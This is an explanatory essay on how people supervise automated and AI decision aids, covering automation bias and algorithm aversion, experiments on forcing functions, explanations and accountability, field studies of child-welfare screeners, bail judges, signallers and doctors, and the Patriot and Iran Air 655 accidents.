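*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In it, three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who did not enjoy demanding thinking.

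The kind of thinking a procedure prompts also matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to supervising an AI agent, in which 214 participants reviewed an AI system's plan for a piece of writing and the resulting draft. Some first had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort, while doing both may even have been counterproductive. But users found the question about changing a step more helpful, so an employer who chose a procedure by staff preference might pick the weaker one. The study's research questions cover over-reliance, effort and users' opinions, but not how often people rejected a sound plan.

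### One airliner, two procedures

Suppose the software at the air-defence console labels an airliner "hostile", even though the aircraft is climbing and its transponder is sending a civilian signal. The soldier can see the label from the start, or she can record her own judgement before it appears.

| Stage | Advice first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| First look | She sees "hostile" and may or may not check the transponder | She has only the radar track and transponder to go on, and records "civilian" |
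| Comparison | Nothing alerts her to a conflict unless she has checked | Her answer and the label visibly conflict |
| Decision | She can fire without having formed a view | To fire, she has to abandon a view she has recorded |
| Later review | The log shows that she followed the label | The log shows that she first thought the aircraft was civilian |

An operator who sees the machine's advice first will catch an error in it only if she decides to check. Recording her own judgement first gives her a second chance, because she can see when the advice conflicts with it and knows that something needs explaining. Reviewers can also tell from the record whether she agreed with the machine or deferred to it.

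When the soldier's first answer conflicts with the software's label, she cannot tell from the conflict alone which is wrong. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 aircraft labelled hostile are airliners, and that she would identify 80% of aircraft correctly on her own. If her mistakes are unrelated to the software's, her first answer will conflict with the label for 40 of the airliners and 190 of the attackers, so the software is right in about five out of six conflicts. If she always keeps her first answer, the team's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. That would still do more good than harm under the ten-to-one weighting of airliners against attackers, but a commander who weights the two errors equally would want her to have a way to resolve the conflicts.

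The other ten airliners produce no conflict because she and the software make the same mistake. There could be many more such cases if a single problem, such as a broken transponder, causes both errors.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice also takes time. At five seconds per aircraft, recording a judgement on all 1,000 would take about 83 minutes, and in an attack those five seconds might be half the time the operator has. A 30-second wait would be impossible. Hospitals and personnel departments have more time for such procedures, and their staff may even prefer them. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which people choosing between job candidates were more satisfied with their decision if they read about the candidates before seeing an automated ranking.

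### Explanations that are cheap to check

An explanation could help an operator resolve a disagreement with the machine by showing where the machine went wrong. If the software shows that it labelled an aircraft hostile because the aircraft was diving, and a soldier can see it climbing, she knows to trust what she sees over the label. But checking an explanation takes effort, and people may instead treat its mere presence as a sign that the machine is competent, which makes them more likely to accept its advice, right or wrong.

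In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In five studies, they asked 731 online participants which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit, and for some participants it also highlighted the route. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall.

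In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people followed wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, the highlighting reduced over-reliance. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but took a lot of effort to follow, and worked no better than giving no explanation. In one version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who used it followed a wrong suggestion. An explanation therefore helps when checking it takes much less effort than solving the problem.

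The highlighted route also raised overall accuracy in the largest mazes, so any extra rejection of good advice did not cancel the benefit. But the explanations were ideal because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. An AI system that labels an aircraft or diagnoses an illness may give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real systems do not provide ideal explanations and that they tested only a low-stakes puzzle.

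Research on more realistic explanations is less encouraging. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total. They conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable to users without improving the accuracy of decisions. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can also reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. They recommend designs that prompt users to verify the advice themselves. But they selected studies of automation bias or over-reliance, so their review is a poor guide to how often explanations make people reject correct advice.

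Individual results also conflict. Ziadeh and Knoche describe studies in which evidence against a recommendation made users spend more time considering it, and others in which it only added to their mental workload. The results might differ partly because the evidence was easier to check in some studies than in others.

### Confidence displays, warnings and hints

A confidence display should help people decide when to check the software's advice. It could flag the unfamiliar aircraft on which the software makes most of its errors, so that the soldier checks those labels and accepts the others quickly. This saves time and makes her less likely to reject correct labels, but only if the software tends to report low confidence when it is wrong. If it reports high confidence in a wrong label, the display gives her another reason to believe it.

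In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence did no better than those who saw only an explanation. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a confidence display for language models that highlights the words in which the model had the least confidence. Highlighting is harder to interpret than a percentage, because a model's confidence can be low when there are several ways to phrase a true statement, and high for every word of a false one.

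The 400 participants answered difficult questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o that could be right or wrong, and answered again. A control group saw ordinary advice. The others saw advice with highlighted words, advice with a warning to verify the answer, or hints from which they had to work out the recommended answer.

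These additions reduced over-reliance but generally also made people follow less of the useful advice. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and worsened people's opinion of the system. Hints led people to rely more on their own judgement but took significantly longer to process. Only the warning made people better at choosing when to rely on the advice, and only on the law-school questions. It may not have helped with counting beans in jars because some beans are hidden, so people cannot check their answer as they can recheck an argument.

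Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had chosen well, as it generally rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they decided correctly. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment also shows that people can still misjudge when to rely on it after committing to a view of their own.

### Someone to argue against the machine

Having operators answer before they see the AI's advice cannot expose an error they share with the machine. An organisation could therefore assign a second person or system to challenge the recommendation. In *Beyond Recommender (2024)*, an AI system took one of three roles: recommending an answer, analysing the evidence or acting as devil's advocate. Whether the AI's performance was high or low, the devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more good advice. The researchers suggest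 that it reduced over-reliance partly by raising objections when the person and the AI agreed on a wrong answer.

That drawback is unsurprising, because a devil's advocate who objects to everything doesn't show the operator which advice is wrong. She has to judge each objection herself, and a clever objection to a correct label may persuade her. A second adviser who gives an honest opinion is more informative. If a second system is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the first's, it will dispute 45 of 50 wrong labels but only 95 of 950 right ones. But two systems that learned from the same data may share many errors, and the second would not dispute those.

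In the three experiments reported in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who always saw an honest second opinion alongside the AI's recommendation followed less wrong advice but also less right advice, whether the opinion came from another person or another AI model. When people could choose whether to ask another person, the second opinion sometimes reduced over-reliance without making them reject more good advice. They may have asked mainly when they had a reason to doubt the recommendation. A voluntary second opinion offers little protection against errors operators don't suspect, because they won't ask for one.

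Discussion may be a better way to use disagreement. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), people gave their own view and then discussed any disagreements with an AI system built on a language model. They followed wrong advice less often than a comparison group, without rejecting right advice more often. The comparison group also answered first and then saw the AI's advice with explanations, so answering first does not explain the difference. Such a discussion could suit a medical team or a hiring panel, but it would take too long for a soldier who has ten seconds to decide.

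### Holding people answerable

All of these methods require effort, and people with little to gain from a right answer may not make that effort. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' largest mazes, participants followed wrong suggestions less often when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. Employers seldom pay staff for each correct decision, but can hold them accountable for their decisions.

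According to Kupfer and colleagues' summary of earlier research, people in flight simulations checked the automation more and showed less automation bias when experimenters made them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The experiment with professional pilots found no such effect.

Kupfer and colleagues tested accountability in a hiring task. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the more detailed pages. One group received basic instructions, and another also received a warning that similar systems make errors. The third group learned that European data-protection law required them to verify the assessment, that they were responsible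 for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most detailed applicant pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

People in the responsibility group felt more responsible, but their checking did not clearly increase and they did not choose better applicants. The warning increased checking on some measures and made people think more highly of their choices, but the choices did not improve. This could be dangerous at work if extra checking makes people more confident but no more accurate. Kupfer and colleagues recommend informing users about errors to improve decision quality, but only participants' own ratings of that quality improved.

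The task may have been too easy to reveal a benefit, since even the group with basic instructions chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average. The score also cannot separate over-reliance from the rejection of good advice, because everyone had to choose exactly five applicants and each unsuitable choice therefore replaced a suitable one.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that making people responsible for how they reached their decision might have worked better, because earlier studies found improvements from accountability for the process but not for the outcome. However, their participants expected to explain their reasoning, so this explanation does not fully account for the result. Kupfer and colleagues also suggest that everyone in an experiment may already expect the researchers to judge them, so an instruction would add little to that feeling.

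The choice of which decisions people must explain could matter as much as whether they are held accountable at all. If an army investigates a soldier every time she overrules the software but never when she follows it, she can protect herself by following it. Asking her to explain a sample of both kinds of decision, including those that turned out well, would give her a reason to check the software's advice without favouring either choice. This would take up time after each shift, and none of these experiments tested it.

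## Studies of people working with deployed systems

Researchers who study people at work can rarely tell which of a machine's recommendations were wrong, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made this partly possible.

### Child-welfare screeners and miscalculated scores

Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk of a child being removed from home or the family being reported again. If the score for removal risk reaches 18, the tool flags the report, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation. For a time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some facts about families, so the tool displayed some wrong scores, though most were close to the right ones.

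De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with those the tool should have shown. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the rest. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the families they investigated in the first group and 15% in the second. The hotline workers were evidently picking out families who needed attention.

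Workers could do this without realising that a score was wrong. They heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct facts. A worker who finds several earlier investigations in a family's file has a reason to send someone, whatever the score. Many had also learned to read these records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that this access and experience probably helped, but they could not vary either to test this. They also wonder whether displaying the facts behind each score would have helped workers spot the zeros, or led them to trust the display and stop opening the records. The workers seem to have corrected one case at a time without discovering the common fault.

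The same researchers reanalysed the episode in a second paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). They found that families whose scores were too low tended to be at higher risk than other families with the same correct score, so the fault had not affected families at random. Workers may therefore have been responding to obvious signs of danger, which would make these errors easier to overcome than most.

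The reanalysis also weakens earlier evidence that workers resisted some wrong flags, even though closing a flagged case required approval. De-Arteaga and colleagues had reported that workers investigated 57% of wrongly flagged reports, compared with 66% of all flagged reports. Fogliato and colleagues compared wrongly flagged reports with similar unflagged ones. Workers investigated the flagged ones more often, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services for the family. With only 41 wrongly flagged reports, neither difference met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Both findings could be true, because workers can resist some wrong flags and follow others.

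Overrides also changed who was investigated. If the tool had decided alone, with the same overall investigation rate, the county would have investigated 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of other reports. Workers using the tool investigated 62% and 53%. The gap was about this narrow before the county introduced the tool, and a narrower gap does not show that the workers' decisions were more accurate.

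The fault made it possible to identify wrong scores, but not wrong overrides. Workers closed about a third of all flagged reports without an investigation, and nobody visited those families to check whether closing the report was right. The study is therefore good evidence that people at work can correct wrong advice (*c* in the earlier formula), but it provides little evidence of how often they reject right advice (*f*).

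Child welfare teams in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed each report and reached an initial decision before looking at any risk score, much like recording one's own judgement first. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned some of these reports to teams that could see the score. The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score, both from closing a report to acting on it.

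Nobody in the transcripts questioned a score that matched the team's decision, but staff usually explained away one that didn't, arguing that the tool overemphasised a family's past or had no data on its present circumstances. In one case of suspected neglect with a score of 19, the team closed the report after a caseworker argued that the boy was not malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school.

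Some of these arguments were reasonable, since the tool did not use the new report. Others rested on guesses about how the tool worked. For example, staff expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool did not use criminal records. Staff had received three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials.

Laboratory experiments suggest that people who commit to an answer first follow wrong advice less often. In Douglas County, staff who answered first followed almost none of the advice that contradicted them. A conflict between a person's answer and the machine's only helps if it leads the person to reconsider. The transcripts cannot show how many of the rejected scores were right, and staff knew that researchers were recording them.

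### Judges whose overrides did harm

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city also overrode an algorithm often, and most of them made worse decisions as a result. The algorithm predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary.

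In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate so they could separate poor predictions from a deliberate preference for leniency or strictness. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores.

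Judges detained some of the people whom the algorithm would have released, so nobody knows what those people would have done if released. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Lenient judges release many of the people whom stricter judges would detain, and the behaviour of those people helps to estimate what detained defendants would have done. The researchers extrapolated from this pattern to estimate what would happen if judges released everyone below a given risk score. The result depends on that extrapolation, though several other ways of doing it gave similar answers.

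On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better judges had no more experience than the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, so a court could not identify them by counting overrides. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants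 fell by up to about 12 percentage points.

These results do not contradict those from Allegheny County, because the two studies measure different things. The hotline study examines what people did when the machine had miscalculated, while the bail study measures the net effect of all overrides. The hotline workers might also have done badly on the second measure. Both studies suggest that overrides help when people know something relevant that the machine does not, but the weaker judges also had access to such information and used it badly.

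People at work may also follow a machine's advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, an economist, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes. A judge who thinks that way may follow a recommendation she doubts, and no one could tell from the court's records whether she agreed with it.

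### Railway signallers who let the system run

Most British railway signallers in one study worked with Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which sets routes for timetabled trains and decides which late train goes first, without needing their approval. ARS does not indicate in advance what it will do, so a signaller who expects a bad decision has to set a different route before it acts, or block ARS from part of the track.

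In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) watched 21 experienced signallers at four control centres and recorded what they were doing every five seconds for 90 minutes. On average, the signallers spent 48% of the time monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea. The share spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%, even though signallers at the same workstation handled almost identical traffic. None left their workstation for as long as three minutes.

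The signallers who intervened least reported more trust in ARS and were more likely to agree that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. Ratings of its competence did not differ clearly between those who intervened most and least, although laboratory studies have usually found that competence matters most. The signallers already largely agreed that ARS performed well in normal conditions and badly during disruption.

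One explanation is that a signaller who can predict the system knows when to leave it alone. But the effect could also run the other way, if signallers learn how ARS behaves by letting it run and those who keep stepping in do not. The researchers measured understanding by asking signallers whether they agreed with a statement, and did not test what they knew. The groups were also small, with eight low-intervention signallers and five high-intervention ones. Across 19 statements and three kinds of activity, the researchers made 57 comparisons and found nine differences at the usual threshold for statistical significance, when about three would be expected by chance. So there is probably some real connection, but any single result could be due to chance.

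No one judged whether the interventions were right, either. A signaller who rarely steps in might be well calibrated or complacent, and Balfe and colleagues note that those who said ARS was easy to understand also spent more time on other things. Teaching people how a system works may not make them challenge it more often. In this study, signallers who understood ARS better tended to challenge it less, which is good only if the challenges they left out were unnecessary.

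### Doctors and pilots without their machines

The hotline workers could disagree with a score because many had learned to judge families without one. Bainbridge predicted that automation would erode such skills. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in doctors. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the video as she works. A common measure of her performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

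The researchers studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They included only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| With at least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| With cancer found | 6 (0.8%) | 8 (1.2%) |

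The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It remained lower after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but other things may have changed between the two periods. *Augmentation or erosion* lists seasonal variation, broader trends and differences in the patients as possible explanations.

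After introducing AI, the centres randomly assigned patients to examinations with or without it, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. Random assignment makes it less likely that doctors kept the easy patients for one type of examination, but it does not make the later patients comparable with those from three months earlier. Centres that had not introduced AI would have been a better comparison, since any seasonal decline should have appeared there too. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts.

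The figures for advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, are less worrying. The Hospitalist reports an average of 0.22 per patient with any adenoma before AI and 0.28 after. Multiplying by the number of such patients gives about 50 advanced adenomas in 795 examinations before and 41 in 648 after, or roughly 6.3 per 100 in both periods. These figures suggest that the doctors found fewer of the less dangerous growths but about as many of the dangerous ones. However, the counts are small, and screening is also meant to find early growths.

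Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, distinguish skill loss from automation bias and complacency, which should disappear once the AI is removed. A doctor who is used to seeing suspicious spots marked might search less carefully for a while without the markings, then recover. Telling these explanations apart would require following doctors for longer after the AI was switched off.

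Other studies point in the opposite direction. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than those who trained without it. Only six doctors took part, so ordinary differences between them could explain the result. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings a reassuring signal. The Polish result is a good reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but it does not establish that AI generally makes them worse.

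A simulator study of airline pilots offers evidence about which skills fade. Stephen Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and his colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. They switched off parts of the automation, introduced instrument failures, graded the pilots' performance and asked them every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand reasonably well. According to Macnamara and colleagues, they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, remembering the next steps and dealing with failed instruments.

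In Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014), Casner compares hand-flying to riding a bicycle, a skill people keep once they have learned it well. Working out where the aircraft is and what has gone wrong takes deliberate thought and needs practice. He says the pilots were fairly good at noticing problems but less good at investigating them. The simulator measured their performance at one point in their careers, so the decline is an inference. Some may never have been good at troubleshooting, which Casner says pilots' training does not really teach.

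Disagreeing with a machine depends mainly on mental skills, such as keeping track of position, which seem to fade faster than the skill of flying by hand. A pilot who can land by hand but has lost track of her position cannot tell whether the computer's route is wrong. Her skill at flying by hand might also give her and her airline false confidence that she could take over.

Operators who lose skill also have more reason to defer to the software. When the soldier at the air-defence console could identify 80% of aircraft on her own, the software was right in about five out of six of their disagreements. If her accuracy falls to 60%, she will dispute 30 of the 50 wrong labels but also 380 of the 950 right ones, and the software will be right in 93% of disagreements. It then makes sense for her to trust it more, which gives her even less practice. She may not notice the decline either. Macnamara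 and colleagues note that experts who use AI keep performing the task, often successfully, and so have little reason to suspect that they could no longer do it alone.

### Supervising AI agents

The doctor, judge and hotline worker each assessed one recommendation at a time. Someone supervising an AI agent faces a series of actions, each of which may depend on earlier ones. If the agent misreads a request at the start, every later step can look sensible on its own. The supervisor then has to check whether the work as a whole serves its purpose, as well as checking each step.

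Small error rates also add up. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right, and its supervisor catches 60% of the wrong steps but also stops 2% of the right ones.

| Steps in the task | Chance of at least one wrong step | Chance that the supervisor misses at least one | Average number of right steps she stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.4% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 10% | 4% | 0.2 |
| 50 | 39% | 18% | 1 |
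| 200 | 87% | 55% | 4 |

In 50-step tasks, she stops the agent needlessly about once per task and catches a real error about once every three tasks. After a few weeks of this, she may well start approving steps without reading them, or let the agent run and check only the result. The table is also based on the optimistic assumptions that she is as alert at step 200 as at step 1 and that errors are independent.

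When a supervisor lets the agent run, her role becomes less like an approver's and more like a railway signaller's. But the signallers had at least five years' experience with a system that did one kind of job, and they knew roughly when it would go wrong. An agent may search files in the morning and rewrite a payment system in the afternoon, so its supervisor may not know where to look for trouble. Some actions, such as sending an email, are also hard to undo by the time she sees them.

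*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column republished in The Straits Times, reports that Amazon has said junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. The senior engineer probably learned to program without AI, and is therefore more likely to have grounds for rejecting a change. The rule also makes clear who has to approve each change.

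But the senior engineer sees a finished change without having followed the choices that led to it, and agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. If she has four hours a day for reviews, she can spend 20 minutes on each of 12 changes, but less than seven minutes on each if agents triple the number. The column cites an eight-month study at an American technology company in which generative AI raised productivity but brought mental fatigue, burnout and weaker decisions. The column gives no figures on how many faulty changes Amazon's reviewers catch or how many good ones they send back, so it doesn't show how well the company's sign-off rule works.

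The rule may also depend on a skill that firms are no longer developing in new engineers. Macnamara and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with AI can perform well without becoming able to do it alone. If that happens to today's junior engineers, they will be less able to review such changes when they become senior. There has not yet been time for anyone to observe this over a career.

Developers can log how often users approve, interrupt or stop their agents, but these counts are hard to interpret. A user who approves 98 of 100 actions may be carefully supervising an excellent agent, or may be missing the mistakes of an average one. If experienced users approve more actions automatically, they may have learned which tasks are safe or become complacent. More interruptions could mean closer attention, worse agents or harder tasks. Users who seldom intervene may also differ from the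 rest in ways the log does not record, such as giving clearer instructions.

To find out which approvals were mistakes, researchers would need experts to re-examine a random sample of actions, including approved ones that caused no visible trouble. Interruptions raise the same problem as detained defendants, because the log does not show what the agent would have done next. With software, researchers can sometimes find out by restarting the agent several times from the same point in a test copy and counting how often it goes wrong, whereas they cannot rerun the case of a family the county never visited.

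## Accident investigations in air defence and aviation

Logs of approvals and interruptions rarely show which decisions were mistakes. After a fatal accident the mistakes are clear, and investigators can often recover what the screens displayed and how many seconds people had to respond. Two well-documented accidents involved operators at real air-defence consoles. A third, a collision between two aircraft, led regulators to forbid pilots from overriding a machine.

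### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks objects in the sky, classifies them and fires missiles at threats, either with an operator's approval or automatically unless someone stops it. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

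In March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, and in April Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew in total. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

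The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary gives the most detail about the Tornado. The Patriot crew's screen displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the airspace. Their training had covered generic threats rather than false alarms, and the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

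Operators had even less of a decision to make in the F/A-18 case, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018). A headquarters officer saw the false missile track and ordered a battery to ready its launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered it to shoot.

The Defense Science Board criticised the identification equipment, which had also performed badly in exercises, and the poor links between batteries and other air defences. It also found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

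With those numbers, crews needed to doubt even very accurate software. If it mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false missile labels in the war. Even if it labelled all nine real missiles correctly, almost a third of its missile labels would be wrong. An operator who knew only that the software classified 99.99% of friendly sorties correctly could easily think a missile label was almost certain to be right.

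John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, blamed the Army for training its crews in a way that emphasised rote drills over judgement, as Kahn and colleagues recount in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Hawley argued that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained operators is in practice fully automatic. He also criticised the equipment, recalling in *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, that he tested an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent so much on it.

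Hawley's account fits what the Defense Science Board found, but it does not show that better training would have prevented the Tornado shootdown. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) cite both shootdowns as cases of automation bias, which they argue requires accessible evidence against the machine's advice. By that standard the Tornado is a doubtful example, because the missing reply to the radio query seemed to confirm the label. Jovchevski and colleagues add that operators had noticed incorrect displays and complied anyway, a detail absent from the Defense Science Board's public summary. A crew trained to look for false alarms might have waited for more evidence, but waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

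### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared with the Iranian military. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

In their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues present this as algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis, the ship's combat system, correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. They cite *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which also states that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft but says only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. If the crew did reject a correct identification, one of the worst accidents in the history of automated air defence was a harmful override.

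Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the Navy's inquiry that no one had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. People had to identify the type themselves. Aegis measured the aircraft's position, speed and height, and investigators could compare those measurements, recorded on its tapes, with what the crew reported. The inquiry was published in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

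| Time (UTC) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft 47 nautical miles away, sending code 6760 in a mode that airliners use | An operator labels it "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles away at 6,160 feet, same code | An operator reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter; another tags it "F-14" on the large screen |
| 06:51 | 29 miles away at 7,000 feet | An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft; the captain raises a hand to acknowledge him |
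| 06:52 | Climbing through about 10,000 feet at 20 miles | The captain holds fire, although he had planned to shoot at 20 miles |
| 06:53 | 16 miles away at 11,230 feet | Crew members hear repeated reports that it is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles away at 12,950 feet and 385 knots | The ship fires; the crew later reports 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had aimed a separate identification device at the airport and did not move its listening window as the airliner flew away. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. The investigators considered this plausible but could not confirm it.

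Aegis did not itself identify the aircraft, so the crew had no machine identification to reject. An operator believed a misleading reading from one of the ship's devices, and a colleague then put "F-14" on the large shared display. Anyone who relied on that label was relying on a human error. The display also could not show altitude in real time, so officers had to read the numbers on a smaller console to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

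The best evidence for the algorithm-aversion reading concerns the captain's main air-defence adviser, who did not check the console in front of him before passing on reports that the aircraft was descending. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". But he trusted colleagues he considered reliable and failed to look at the altitude, rather than reading it and dismissing it. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. That supports the weaker claim that accurate information was available on the ship but did not reach the person who needed it.

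Nobody has fully explained the reports of a descent. A psychiatrist and a physiologist who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced that they face an attack may misperceive information that contradicts it. The tapes suggest two other possibilities. Aegis recorded 7,800 feet only after the missile hit, so some witnesses may have remembered a reading from the falling wreckage as an earlier one. The system had also changed the airliner's track number, and anyone who looked up the old number after it was reassigned would have seen another aircraft's data. An operator opened the old number at 06:52, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew later reported.

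Captain Will Rogers had other reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The aircraft was flying towards his ship and did not answer warnings. But five of the nine warnings went out on the military distress frequency, and the wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. The flight had also left 27 minutes late, so it did not match the timetable the crew consulted. American ships in the region had challenged aircraft 150 times in the previous month, and only two of those challenges were to airliners. Rogers knew of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and he spent most of that time directing the fight with the gunboats. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers actually had less than a minute to decide.

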